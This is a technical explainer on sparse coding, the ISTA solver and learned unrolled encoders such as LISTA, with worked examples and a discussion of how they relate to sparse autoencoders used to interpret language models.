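# Learned encoders for sparse coding and their use in sparse autoencoders

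## Background: sparse coding, iterative solvers and sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding describes a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large collection. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers proposed it in the 1990s to explain how the early visual cortex represents images, and from signal processing, where the same idea underlies compression formats such as JPEG. Interpretability researchers now apply it to the activations of neural networks, the vectors of numbers that a network computes between its input and output. Finding the weights normally requires an iterative solver, which starts from scratch on each vector. A learned encoder is a small neural network trained to output those weights in one step or a few. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a widely used tool for interpreting language models, uses an encoder with only one step, which may not be enough.

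### The objective and its two tasks

Write x for the input, a vector of m numbers, and D for the dictionary, a matrix with m rows and n columns. Each column of D is an atom. The code z holds one weight per atom, so that Dz is the reconstruction of x. Sparse coding looks for the code that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the code (the sum of the absolute values of its weights) multiplied by a positive constant λ, which sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. The support of the code is the set of atoms with non-zero weight, and the code's L0 is the number of atoms in that set.

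Two tasks share this objective, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) distinguishes them. In sparse inference, the dictionary D is given and the task is to find the code of each input. In dictionary learning, D is also unknown, and the objective, summed over a whole dataset, is minimised over D and all the codes together. Dictionary learning also needs a limit on the size of the atoms. Multiplying every atom by ten and dividing every weight by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the penalty tenfold, so an unconstrained optimiser would enlarge the atoms without end. The usual remedy, adopted in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai et al., 2026), is to cap the length of each atom at 1. The joint problem is still not convex, so an optimiser can settle in a local minimum that is not the best one. The problem is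 convex when either D or the codes are held fixed, and a common method alternates between optimising D and optimising the codes.

Most dictionaries of interest are overcomplete, meaning they have more atoms than dimensions (n > m). The extra atoms allow sparser descriptions. In an example from Buchanan and colleagues, the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary for handwritten digits end up looking like pieces of pen stroke, and each digit can be described with only a few of them. But overcompleteness also means that a given x has infinitely many exact codes.

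*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with three colours in a plane. Red is the atom (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red with weights (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with weights (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on the point (1/3, 0). Allowing only non-negative weights, with at most two non-zero at a time, removes the ambiguity, but salmon and white, which need all three atoms, can no longer be represented.

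### Why the L1 norm stands in for the count

An L0 penalty encourages sparsity directly, but it is hard to minimise because there are so many possible supports to search. Choosing ten active atoms from a thousand already allows about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. L0 also provides no useful gradient, because it jumps by one when a weight leaves zero and is flat everywhere else.

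The L1 norm rises linearly with the size of each weight and makes the inference problem convex. (Klindt and colleagues call the L1 problem non-convex and NP-hard, but that description fits the problem that penalizes the count of nonzero weights.) The L1 norm also produces exact zeros, because it pushes a weight toward zero equally hard at any nonzero size, whereas a squared penalty pushes less as the weight shrinks. In the colour example, every code of the form (1/3 + t, t, t) reaches the same point. For t ≥ 0, its L1 norm is 1/3 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, where the code is the dark red, (1/3, 0, 0).

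How well the L1 norm works as a substitute depends on the dictionary. Buchanan and colleagues explain that the right code can be recovered efficiently when the atoms are incoherent, meaning nearly orthogonal to one another, and the code is sparse enough. A dictionary learned from data may not meet that condition. A second drawback is that the L1 norm penalizes the size of a weight as well as its presence, so even the weights that belong in the code come out too small. Statisticians have known about this shrinkage since the 1990s.

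### One step of ISTA

The standard solver is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) credits to Daubechies and co-workers in 2004. Plain gradient descent does not apply directly because the L1 norm is not differentiable at zero, so ISTA treats the two terms of the objective separately.

Call the error term g(z) = ½‖x − Dz‖². Its gradient is −Dᵀ(x − Dz): take what the current code leaves unexplained and measure its inner product with each atom. Now choose a number L at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. That eigenvalue is the steepest curvature of g in any direction, so a bowl of curvature L that touches g at the current z lies on or above it everywhere:

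g(u) ≤ g(z) − (u − z)ᵀDᵀ(x − Dz) + (L/2)‖u − z‖²

Add λ‖u‖₁ to the right-hand side and look for the u that minimises the sum. Completing the square leaves, up to a constant,

(L/2)‖u − v‖² + λ‖u‖₁, where v = z + (1/L)Dᵀ(x − Dz)

The vector v is an ordinary gradient step of size 1/L. And the expression now falls apart into n separate problems, one per weight, each of which one can solve by hand. If the entry of v is greater than λ/L, the best u is that entry minus λ/L. If it is less than −λ/L, the best u is the entry plus λ/L. In between, the best u is zero. This rule is soft thresholding, written

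h_θ(v) = sign(v) · max(|v| − θ, 0)

with threshold θ = λ/L. One step of ISTA is therefore

z_new = h_{λ/L}( z + (1/L)Dᵀ(x − Dz) )

Each step minimises an upper bound that touches the true objective at the current code, so the objective cannot increase. The condition on L guarantees this bound. If L is smaller, the quadratic approximation may fall below g and the step can overshoot. A much larger L makes the steps needlessly short. *Learned Greedy Method (LGM)* (2020) states the condition as a strict inequality and notes that ISTA then reaches the global minimum of the L1 problem.

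Multiplying out the step gives a second form, which looks more like a neural network:

z_new = h_{λ/L}( W_e x + S z ), with W_e = (1/L)Dᵀ and S = I − (1/L)DᵀD

S is the mutual inhibition matrix. Its off-diagonal entries are the negated inner products between atoms, divided by L, so an atom that already has positive weight lowers the weights of others that point in a similar direction. This effect is called explaining away.

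Even in a small example, ISTA can take many steps to remove an atom that is not in the input. Suppose the dictionary D has two atoms in the plane, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the input is exactly the first atom. L is 1.8, the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, and λ is 0.1. Starting from zero, the first step gives the weights 0.50 and 0.39. The second atom gets a substantial weight because it overlaps with the first. The second step gives 0.55 and 0.34. The second weight doesn't reach zero until the nineteenth step, and the first then settles at 0.9 instead of 1 because of the shrinkage.

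FISTA, a faster version of ISTA that Beck and Teboulle published in 2009, adds momentum by taking each step from a point pushed further along the direction of the last change. This improves the error bound after t steps from order 1/t to order 1/t². *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019) still calls this rate slow.

### Superposition and the hope of readable features

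The motivation for finding sparse codes of network activations is a hypothesis about what those activations are made of. Researchers who tried to understand networks one neuron at a time found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains this by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a text being in French, and the network represents it as a direction in activation space. When several features are present, their directions add up, each scaled by the strength of its feature.

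A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. If a network uses these directions for its features, the features interfere, because a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. The interference stays small if features are sparse, since few of them are active together. Elhage and colleagues studied small networks on synthetic data, and they say it is very unclear how far their findings carry over to real networks.

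In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tighten the definition by requiring that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder of a specified kind can recover each feature to within a stated tolerance. Their "decoder" maps activations to features, which is what the encoder does in an SAE.

If the hypothesis holds, an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of many, and recovering the features is a sparse coding problem. Ivanitskiy and colleagues state the assumption in this form, with non-negative weights and at most k of them active, where k is far smaller than the number of neurons, which is itself far smaller than the number of features. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, shows that recovery is possible with high probability when the number of dimensions exceeds a bound on the order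 of k log(n/k), where n is the number of features. That result assumes the directions are known. Klindt and colleagues point out that they are unknown for a trained network, so the dictionary has to be learned from the activations.

Researchers also hope that the atoms learned in this way match concepts people recognise. This is a separate assumption and less well supported, since nothing in the objective refers to meaning. Elhage and colleagues deliberately allow for features that people do not understand, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might discover before any chemist does. Shi and colleagues add that a feature people can describe well in words is not necessarily one the network uses. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite evidence that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. A dictionary of separate atoms can capture those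 features only in pieces.

### The basic sparse autoencoder

An SAE learns the dictionary and a way of computing codes at the same time. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and outputs a code; its decoder is linear and rebuilds x from the code:

z = ReLU( W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc )

x̂ = Dz + b_dec

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. The decoder matrix D is the dictionary, W_enc has one row per atom, and b_enc and b_dec are vectors of learned offsets. One entry of the code, together with its encoder row and its atom, makes up a latent. Training adjusts all of these parameters by gradient descent to minimise, on average over a large collection of activations,

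‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This is the same sparse coding objective. Omitting the factor of one half only changes the scale of λ, and the offset b_dec amounts to shifting the data.

For non-negative codes, soft thresholding reduces to max(v − θ, 0), which is a ReLU with a negative offset. When ISTA starts from a code of zero, its first step multiplies x by (1/L)Dᵀ, subtracts λ/L and applies the ReLU. An SAE encoder has the same form, but training can move W_enc and the offsets away from ISTA's values. Buchanan and colleagues therefore describe the SAE as a one-layer version of LISTA (learned ISTA) trained with a different loss.

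In sparse inference, a solver optimises the weights in z separately for each x, whereas an SAE optimises only the network's parameters and uses the encoder's output as z. This is called amortised inference because the computation spent training one function is spread over every later input, with no new optimisation for each. Amos traces the term to variational inference, a family of methods that approximate probability distributions by optimisation. He sets fully amortised models, which output an answer without evaluating the objective again, apart from semi-amortised ones, which build steps of a solver into the network. An SAE encoder is fully amortised once trained. This is attractive for large datasets because the alternative that Klindt and colleagues describe runs a solver at every training step of the dictionary and again for each new sample.

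Given enough steps, ISTA is guaranteed to reach the minimum of the L1 problem for any input, but a fixed encoder can miss it by a margin called the amortisation gap. Training can correct some of the errors a single step makes. In the example with two atoms, an encoder whose rows are those of D⁻¹ would return the weights 1 and 0 in one step. An overcomplete dictionary has no such inverse, because a matrix with more columns than rows maps some different codes to the same vector. No choice of W_enc can therefore cancel all the overlaps between atoms at the same time.

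## Building an encoder by unrolling a solver

A single matrix cannot cancel all the overlaps in an overcomplete dictionary. ISTA corrects its first estimate by repeating the same short computation, and a network can repeat that computation a few times with learned matrices. Gregor and LeCun (2010) built such a network in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* and named it learned ISTA, or LISTA. They wanted sparse codes for object recognition, which requires a code for every patch of every image, so the several dozen iterations that FISTA may take are too slow. The survey *Deep Unfolding* (2025) treats LISTA as the origin of a family of methods that turn a solver's iterations into network layers.

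### Turning iterations into layers

With W as a shorter name for the matrix W_e, ISTA is the recursion

z(t+1) = h_θ( Wx + S z(t) ), with W = Dᵀ/L, S = I − DᵀD/L and θ = λ/L

starting from z(0) = 0. The product of the filter matrix W and the input stays the same from step to step, so only the mutual inhibition matrix S can revise the code.

This recursion has the form of a recurrent neural network that applies the same layer at every step, with x as its fixed input. Unrolling it means choosing the number of steps in advance and writing each step as a layer. Gregor and LeCun then learn every entry of W, every entry of S and a separate threshold for each atom, rather than keeping the values given by the dictionary. For 400 atoms and inputs of 100 numbers, W has 40,000 entries, S has 160,000, and there are 400 thresholds.

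In the original design, all layers share one W, one S and one set of thresholds. Later versions often give each layer its own, as in the definition of LISTA in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026). This makes the network more flexible and multiplies the number of parameters by the number of layers.

Trained matrices can do better than the ones ISTA prescribes because ISTA's values guarantee only that no step raises the objective, not that the code after three steps is the best one possible. Training can also choose ISTA's values, so the best W, S and θ do at least as well on the training data as ISTA stopped at the same depth, although gradient descent may not find them. Moreau and Bruna (2016) argue that ISTA and FISTA belong to a class of methods for a very broad set of convex problems, and do not use the structure of the particular problem or the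 distribution of its inputs. A network trained on one dictionary and one kind of input can use both.

In 2010, Gregor and LeCun learned the matrices W and S, rather than computing them as in ISTA, for the sake of speed. They trained the dictionary first and kept it fixed while they trained the encoder, so they could have computed both matrices exactly. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) gives a different reason for learning the matrices, which is that nobody assumes the dictionary is known or fixed in sparse coding. That does not match the 2010 procedure.

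With ISTA's values, any code that the recursion leaves unchanged minimises the L1 objective. Once the values are trained, such a code usually does not minimise it, and running the network for longer is not guaranteed to bring the code closer to a minimiser.

### The forward pass and the loss

For an input x and a chosen number of iterations T, LISTA computes

b = Wx, z(0) = h_θ(b)

and then, for t = 1 up to T,

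c(t) = b + S z(t−1), z(t) = h_θ(c(t))

The output is z(T). LISTA's z(0) is what ISTA reaches after its first step from zero, so the two numberings differ by one. With T = 0, the network makes no correction and is a one-step encoder like an SAE's, which Buchanan and colleagues count as one layer. Each further iteration adds one multiplication by S and one more thresholding.

Training needs a target for each input. Sparse coding of natural data has no true code to compare with, so Gregor and LeCun run a solver to convergence on each training input x_p and take its answer, z*_p, as the target. The loss over P training inputs is

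(1/P) Σ_p ½‖z*_p − z_p(T)‖²

where z_p(T) is the network's output for x_p. This is a supervised loss on the code itself. It contains neither the reconstruction error nor the L1 penalty, and both enter only through the solver that produced the targets. The expensive optimisation therefore happens during training, once for each training input, and later inputs cost only T multiplications by S on top of the first product.

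Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the parameters with a decreasing step size. Backpropagation starts with the difference between z(T) and the target. At each thresholding step, the gradient passes unchanged through entries whose weight is non-zero and stops at the others, because soft thresholding has slope one outside its flat region and slope zero inside it. Multiplying by Sᵀ then carries the gradient to the previous layer. Because all the layers share S, the gradient for S is the sum of their contributions. If an atom's weight is wrongly zero at the last step, no gradient flows back through it for that input, a drawback that Gregor and LeCun acknowledge. They still kept soft thresholding because smoother functions gave almost the same accuracy.

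### Explaining away, in three atoms

The matrix S lets the network perform explaining away. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, give a version of the usual example, in which either rain or a sprinkler could have wetted a lawn. Seeing that the roof is also wet makes rain more likely. The sprinkler then becomes less likely, even though the grass is as wet as before, because rain now accounts for the water.

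The same thing happens between overlapping atoms. Suppose the codes are non-negative, λ = 0.1, and the dictionary has three atoms in the plane: (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Atom 2 has an inner product of 0.8 with atom 1 and 0.6 with atom 3, while atoms 1 and 3 are at right angles. If the input is atom 1, x = (1, 0), the best code is (0.9, 0, 0), which includes the usual shrinkage of 0.1.

For x = (1, 0), a one-step encoder that computes Dᵀx and subtracts 0.1 gets inner products of 1, 0.8 and 0 and returns (0.9, 0.7, 0). Atom 2 gets a large weight although atom 1 already accounts for the whole input. Changing the threshold or the shape of the activation function does not help, because the same inner product can require different weights. The input 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6), a weaker copy of atom 2, also has an inner product of 0.8 with atom 2, but the right weight for atom 2 is 0.7 for that input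 and zero for x = (1, 0).

A different encoder row could tell these two inputs apart, but it would confuse others. Vafaii and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a model in which each atom is independently on or off and the input is the sum of the active atoms plus Gaussian noise. In this model, if an atom overlaps another without being parallel to it, no choice of encoder row, offset and scalar function gives the exact probability that the atom is on for every possible input. The theorem does not establish how large the error is on the inputs that actually occur, and a small enough error might not matter in practice.

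ISTA does explain atom 2 away, but about as slowly as it did with two atoms. For this dictionary the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD is 2, so the step size is 0.5 and the threshold 0.05. From zero, the first three codes are

(0.45, 0.35, 0), (0.535, 0.345, 0), (0.58, 0.31, 0)

The weight of atom 2 falls by less than 0.01 on the second step and doesn't reach zero until the twenty-first. ISTA's S has 0.5 on its diagonal and −0.4 between atoms 1 and 2, which is mild inhibition.

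An encoder with a single correction can get there at once if the inhibition is stronger. Keep W = Dᵀ and a threshold of 0.1, so that the network starts from the same thresholded code as before, and let the rows of S be

(1.531, −1.969, 0), (−1.969, 1.531, 0), (0, −0.6, 0)

For x = (1, 0), multiplying the first row of S by the starting code (0.9, 0.7, 0) gives almost zero, so the first entry of c(1) stays at 1 and the threshold lowers it to 0.9. The second row gives −0.70, which lowers the second entry from 0.8 to 0.1, and the threshold then reduces it to zero. The third entry is negative and becomes zero. The code after one correction is (0.9, 0, 0).

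The numbers in S come from two equations. If a is the effect of each of the first two atoms on itself and b is the effect of each on the other, the first weight stays the same when 0.9a + 0.7b = 0, and the second falls to the threshold when 0.8 + 0.7a + 0.9b = 0.1. The solution is a = 1.531 and b = −1.969. By symmetry, the same values work when the input is atom 2, and the −0.6 in the last row then suppresses atom 3. On a training set that contains only atoms 1 and 2, this network's loss is zero up to rounding.

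### What the correction learns about its inputs

Atom 3 was not in that training set, and the same network handles it badly.

| Input | Thresholded start | After one correction | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom 1, (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.7, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0) |
| Atom 2, (0.8, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.9, 0.5) | (0, 0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9, 0) |
| Atom 3, (0, 1) | (0, 0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.27, 0.60) | (0, 0, 0.9) |

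When the input is atom 3, the thresholded start puts the largest weight on the right atom and a smaller, false weight on atom 2. The correction then makes the code worse, raising the sparse coding objective from 0.24 to 0.76. A code of all zeros would score 0.5, and the best code scores 0.095. During training, a large negative contribution from atom 1 always offset the large positive diagonal entry in the second row of S. Atom 1 is inactive here, so the weight on atom 2 more than doubles. ISTA, which does not rely on assumptions about the input, removes atom 2 on its tenth step and then approaches the best code.

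Milder changes to the input cause smaller errors. If the input is twice atom 1, (2, 0), the network returns about (1.86, 0.06, 0), while the correct code is (1.9, 0, 0). This S handles a stronger copy of a familiar input fairly well but fails when an unfamiliar atom appears.

Running extra iterations also departs from the training conditions. Applying the same correction a second time to the correct code for atom 1 changes it to (2.28, 0, 0). A third application gives (4.39, 0, 0), and the weight keeps growing. Gregor and LeCun warn that a network run for more steps than it was trained for need not converge to the optimal code. The mistake has apparently persisted, since *Learned iterative networks* (2025) criticises many papers for wrongly claiming that more unrolled steps give a better approximation to the minimiser. A learned iterative network is therefore a choice of architecture, and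 what it computes depends on the loss and the data.

Gregor and LeCun attributed the speed-up to the dependence on the training distribution. They wanted good codes only for vectors "drawn from the same distribution as our training samples", not for all possible vectors. Melnyk and Neumayer attach the same condition to the speed-up on new data. They also describe later theory in which good recovery of every sufficiently sparse code requires a fixed relation between S and W, known as weight coupling.

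Learning even a few parameters can introduce this dependence. In *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026) kept ISTA's matrices and learned only its step sizes, one per iteration. They trained on 1,000 problems that used a random dictionary of 500 atoms in 250 dimensions and codes in which each atom was active with probability 0.1. For the shifted test, they kept the dictionary and raised the standard deviation of the active weights from 2 to 3. The learned schedule's average loss became much worse. It still solved many of the shifted problems, and the researchers infer that it diverged on a small number of them. Training did not constrain the step sizes to stay below the limit for which ISTA's guarantee holds. A second schedule, trained against the worst case within a set distance of the training data, still performed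 well under the shift.

LISTA's full matrices have far more free parameters than a list of step sizes, so LISTA is probably at least as exposed to this problem, though Ranjan and colleagues did not test those matrices. This matters in practice for SAEs because an encoder trained on activations from ordinary text may later be used on unusual text. That text may contain combinations of features that were rare in training, for which the learned correction is based on the fewest examples.

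### Learned coordinate descent

The 2010 paper also unrolls coordinate descent, in the form Li and Osher published in 2009, which changes one weight at a time. It starts with a vector b = Dᵀx. At each step, it thresholds b to get a candidate code, finds the atom whose weight would change most, and updates only that weight. It then adjusts b for the other atoms using a single column of S, which here is I − DᵀD. Each step takes on the order of n operations for n atoms, compared with n² for a full multiplication by S.

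On the three-atom example, this method finds the right code for each atom after one update, with no training. For x = (1, 0), b starts as (1, 0.8, 0), and the largest change is to give atom 1 a weight of 0.9. The column of S for atom 1 then lowers the second entry of b by 0.72, to 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the code is (0.9, 0, 0). Inputs that consist of a single atom are the easiest case for a rule that picks the largest change, but the comparison shows that ISTA is slow here partly because it moves all the weights at once.

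Learned coordinate descent (LCoD) runs this procedure for a fixed number of steps and trains W, S and the thresholds as in LISTA. Choosing which atom to update creates kinks in the network's function, but Gregor and LeCun report that these do little harm to stochastic gradient descent. With zero steps, LCoD is again the one-step encoder.

### The 2010 results

In the main experiment, Gregor and LeCun used 10 × 10 pixel patches from photographs in the Berkeley image database, with the mean removed and the variance normalised. They trained two dictionaries with λ = 0.5, one of 100 atoms and one of 400, which is four times overcomplete. The atoms became oriented edge detectors, as they usually do in sparse coding of natural images. Gregor and LeCun then trained the encoders on codes computed by a solver and measured the squared distance between the predicted and optimal codes.

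| Dictionary | FISTA, one iteration | One step, scaled tanh | One step, soft thresholding | LISTA, one iteration | LISTA, three | LISTA, seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 atoms | 21 | 8.6 | 3.29 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 400 atoms | 22 | 10.7 | 4.82 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.62 |

The encoder with the scaled tanh comes from predictive sparse decomposition, an earlier method by the same group, described in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun, 2010). The tanh is steep around zero, which makes weights near zero hard to produce. Replacing it with soft thresholding cuts the error by more than half. Gregor and LeCun also let training find the function's shape. The result looked like soft thresholding with slightly rounded corners and was only slightly more accurate, so the one-step encoder's remaining error had little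 to do with the activation function.

One correction through S then cut the error roughly in half again for both dictionaries. FISTA needed 18 iterations to match that single LISTA iteration with 100 atoms, and 35 with 400. Gregor and LeCun report this as a speed-up of about 20 times for approximate codes. Counting iterations somewhat overstates LISTA's advantage when the dictionary is overcomplete. With 400 atoms, multiplying by a dense S takes 160,000 multiplications per iteration, whereas FISTA can multiply by D and then by Dᵀ for 80,000. After accounting for that and for the first product Wx, LISTA's advantage with 400 atoms is about 14 to 1.

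Increasing the number of iterations from one to seven cut the error by about two thirds with the 100-atom dictionary but only by about a third with the 400-atom one. The second result is more relevant to SAEs, which are usually overcomplete, and it suggests that the first correction may bring most of the benefit. However, the error is the distance to the solver's code on patches from the training distribution, so it does not measure how well the codes reconstruct the patches or how well the encoder works on other images.

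Multiplying by S takes the most computation, so Gregor and LeCun tried two ways to shrink it. One wrote S as a product of two thin matrices. The other held some of its entries at zero throughout training, choosing those that are smallest in I − DᵀD, which correspond to the pairs of atoms that overlap least. Removing entries worked better than lowering the rank. With about 80 per cent of them removed, the error of LISTA with one iteration rose from about 1.6 to about 2.0. Most of the useful competition is therefore between atoms in the minority of pairs that overlap strongly. An SAE needs some reduction of this kind, since Vafaii and colleagues use dictionaries of 16,000 to 524,000 latents, and even at 16,000 a full S would have 256 million entries.

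LCoD gave similar gains with less computation. Five of its steps matched 100 steps of ordinary coordinate descent, and its error was below 2 after 20 steps, which together take much less computation than one LISTA iteration. With many steps, an LCoD network with random initial matrices did worse than ordinary coordinate descent, but starting the training from the solver's matrices improved the result considerably. With few steps, the same initialisation seemed to make LCoD worse, although Gregor and LeCun mention this only in passing and print no data. *Deep Unfolding* generally recommends starting from the solver's parameters and says this often speeds up training and improves generalisation. If the 2010 observation holds up, it is a reason to test that advice on encoders with only one or two corrections, where the best matrices may lie far from the solver's, as they do in the three-atom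 example.

In their last experiment, Gregor and LeCun tested whether better codes are also more useful. They computed codes for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and trained a logistic regression classifier on them to recognise the digits. In one version, each image of 28 × 28 pixels got a single code of 784 weights. The classifier misread 5.24 per cent of test digits with codes from ten steps of ordinary coordinate descent, 2.32 per cent with codes from ten steps of LCoD, and 2.15 per cent with codes from the solver run to convergence. In the other version, each image got 25 codes of 256 weights, one for each of 25 overlapping patches. The error rates were then 1.58 per cent for ten steps of coordinate descent, 1.42 for ten steps of LCoD, and 1.33 at convergence. Gregor and LeCun treat differences of less than 0.1 points as insignificant, so on patches LCoD with ten steps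 was as good as the full solver.

The one-step encoder also did well on this test, with classification errors of 2.65 per cent on whole images and 1.66 per cent on patches without any corrections. On patches, going from zero to 50 LCoD steps cut the distance to the optimal code tenfold, from 0.70 to 0.07, but reduced the classification error only from 1.66 to 1.39 per cent. These digit results may understate how much the corrections help interpretability, because a classifier can learn to compensate for an encoder that regularly activates two similar atoms together, while a person who reads the atoms one by one to find out what a network represents has no such help.

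## Choosing the correction terms

LISTA puts no constraints on W and S, which is risky. In the three-atom example, a correction fitted to two atoms made the code for the third worse. Later designs restrict the correction or compute part of it from the dictionary. Most of them come from compressed sensing, where the dictionary is known and every input has a true sparse code z*, so that x = Dz* plus noise. The goal there is to recover z*, whereas LISTA was originally trained to match the solver's L1 minimiser. These two goals favour different corrections.

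### Weight coupling

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, asked which values of W and S would let a network recover every sparse code if it had enough layers. Each layer t has its own W(t), S(t) and threshold θ(t). They proved that, as t grows, the thresholds must approach zero and S(t) must approach I − W(t)D. Substituting the second condition into the LISTA step gives

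z(t+1) = h_θ(t)( z(t) + W(t)(x − Dz(t)) )

The correction is now W(x − Dz), where the residual x − Dz is the part of the input that the current code leaves unexplained. ISTA has the same form, with W fixed at Dᵀ/L. Here W is learned, and S is determined by W and D, which is why the method is called weight coupling. With 400 atoms and 100-dimensional inputs, this reduces the number of trained matrix entries per layer from 200,000 to 40,000.

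The proof is short, and Melnyk and Neumayer give a tidy version of it. Suppose there is no noise and the network has almost converged, so that z(t) and z(t+1) are both close to z*. For an active atom with positive weight, soft thresholding just subtracts θ. The step then reads z* ≈ Sz* + WDz* − θ at that atom, or

(I − S − WD)z* ≈ −θ

The network must also recover the code 2z*, which has the same support. Doubling the code doubles the left side but leaves the right side unchanged, which is possible only if θ is close to zero. Multiplying any sparse code by I − S − WD then gives nearly zero at the code's active atoms. Applying this to every pair of atoms shows that all entries of the matrix are nearly zero. The argument requires uniform convergence over all allowed codes and a bounded S.

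ISTA keeps its threshold constant and converges to the L1 minimiser, whose weights are too small. A network that recovers the true weights has to stop shrinking them, so its threshold must fall towards zero. A large threshold is still useful at the start because it keeps wrong atoms out while the code is still rough. *Hybrid ISTA* (2022) reports that the thresholds in its trained networks started relatively large and fell towards zero.

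Coupling also makes fast convergence possible. Chen and colleagues choose W so that its row for atom i has an inner product of exactly 1 with that atom, and the largest inner product between any row and the other atoms is as small as possible. This minimum is the generalised mutual coherence μ. Let e(t) be the largest total error, ‖z(t) − z*‖₁, over all codes with at most s active atoms and weights no larger than B, and set θ(t) = μe(t).

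An atom outside the support receives only leakage from the errors of the active atoms. The leakage is at most μe(t), so the threshold removes it and no wrong atom ever becomes active. For an active atom, the inner product of 1 cancels its own previous error exactly. What remains is leakage from the other active atoms, of which there are at most s − 1, plus the threshold. Adding these up over the support gives

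e(t+1) ≤ (s − 1)μe(t) + sμe(t) = (2s − 1)μe(t)

If (2s − 1)μ is less than 1, the error falls by at least a constant factor at every layer (linear convergence), whereas ISTA's general bound falls only as 1/t.

The three-atom dictionary, with atoms (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), satisfies this condition for codes with one active atom. A best choice of W has the rows

(1, −0.5), (0.714, 0.714), (−0.333, 1)

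and μ is 0.714. With weights of at most 1, the first three thresholds are 0.71, 0.51 and 0.36. If the input is any one of the atoms, the layers return 0.29, 0.49 and 0.64 for that atom and zero for the other two, and after ten layers the error is 0.035. This is slower than the free correction, but it works for all three atoms. With two active atoms, (2s − 1)μ is 2.1 and the guarantee is gone.

The condition is strict for real dictionaries. The product WD has ones on its diagonal but a rank of at most m, so its other entries cannot all be small. Their root mean square, and therefore μ, is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For 16,384 atoms and 768-dimensional activations, this bound is 0.035, so even an ideal dictionary would have a guarantee only for codes with at most 14 active atoms. The limit would be lower for a learned dictionary, in which some atoms point in similar directions.

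Networks can do well far outside this range. Chen and colleagues tested 16-layer networks on a random Gaussian dictionary of 500 atoms in 250 dimensions, with each atom active with probability 0.1. The test codes had 50 active atoms on average, while the theorem covers at most 11 by the same arithmetic. Without noise, the coupled network's error still fell exponentially with depth. This is probably because the tests average over random codes, while the theorem concerns the worst one.

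In the same tests, an ordinary LISTA with unconstrained matrices approached the coupled form in its later layers. The coupled network matched its final accuracy and was more accurate at intermediate layers. Borgerding and Schniter (2016), in *Onsager-Corrected Deep Learning for Sparse Linear Inverse Problems*, had constrained LISTA's matrices in a nearly identical setting and found that this made the network worse, so the benefit may depend on how the network is trained. Chen and colleagues trained theirs one layer at a time with decaying learning rates.

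With noise, the error stops falling once it reaches a level proportional to the noise. The theorem also shows only that good parameters exist, and *Variational Learning ISTA* (2024) notes that training may not find them. Melnyk and Neumayer prove the theorem again in 2026, and *Deep Unfolding* reports that later work extended it to groups of inputs that share one support.

### Support selection

Even a network with falling thresholds shrinks correct weights in its early layers, and the error carries over into the next residual. Chen and colleagues' second refinement, support selection, avoids shrinking the weights most likely to be correct. Before thresholding, layer t selects the p(t) per cent of entries with the largest magnitudes. Those above the threshold pass through unchanged. All other entries go through ordinary soft thresholding, which sets any below the threshold to zero.

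The percentage grows with depth t as p(t) = min(p·t, p_max), because evidence about the support improves in later layers. For the coupled network, Chen and colleagues set p to 1.2 and p_max to 13, slightly above the 10 per cent of atoms that were active on average. Support selection adds no trained parameters, but p and p_max have to be set by hand, and setting them well requires a rough idea of the code's L0.

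Each exempt atom removes one threshold term from the error bound. If at least q active atoms are exempt for every allowed code, the factor (2s − 1)μ becomes (2s − 1 − q)μ. In the three-atom example, exempting the largest entry makes the first layer return the exact weight of 1 instead of 0.29. If the weight is only 0.5, it stays below the threshold for two layers and becomes exact at the third. Exemption doesn't help a weak atom until the threshold falls below its weight, so Chen and colleagues can prove a strict improvement only for later layers, and only for codes that are large enough compared with the noise.

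The gain was large on synthetic codes from about the tenth layer on, but much smaller on photographs. The test on photographs used a dictionary of 512 atoms learned from patches of 256 pixels. The patches were compressed with a random matrix, and networks were trained to restore them. Coupling and support selection together improved on plain LISTA by 0.08 decibels when the compressed patch kept 20 per cent of the original dimensions, and by 0.40 decibels at 60 per cent. Plain LISTA was 2.8 decibels better than TVAL3, a conventional solver, at both levels of compression. Image patches are only approximately sparse, so the assumptions of the theorems fail. In that respect, photographs are a better guide to network activations than synthetic codes are.

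### Analytic LISTA

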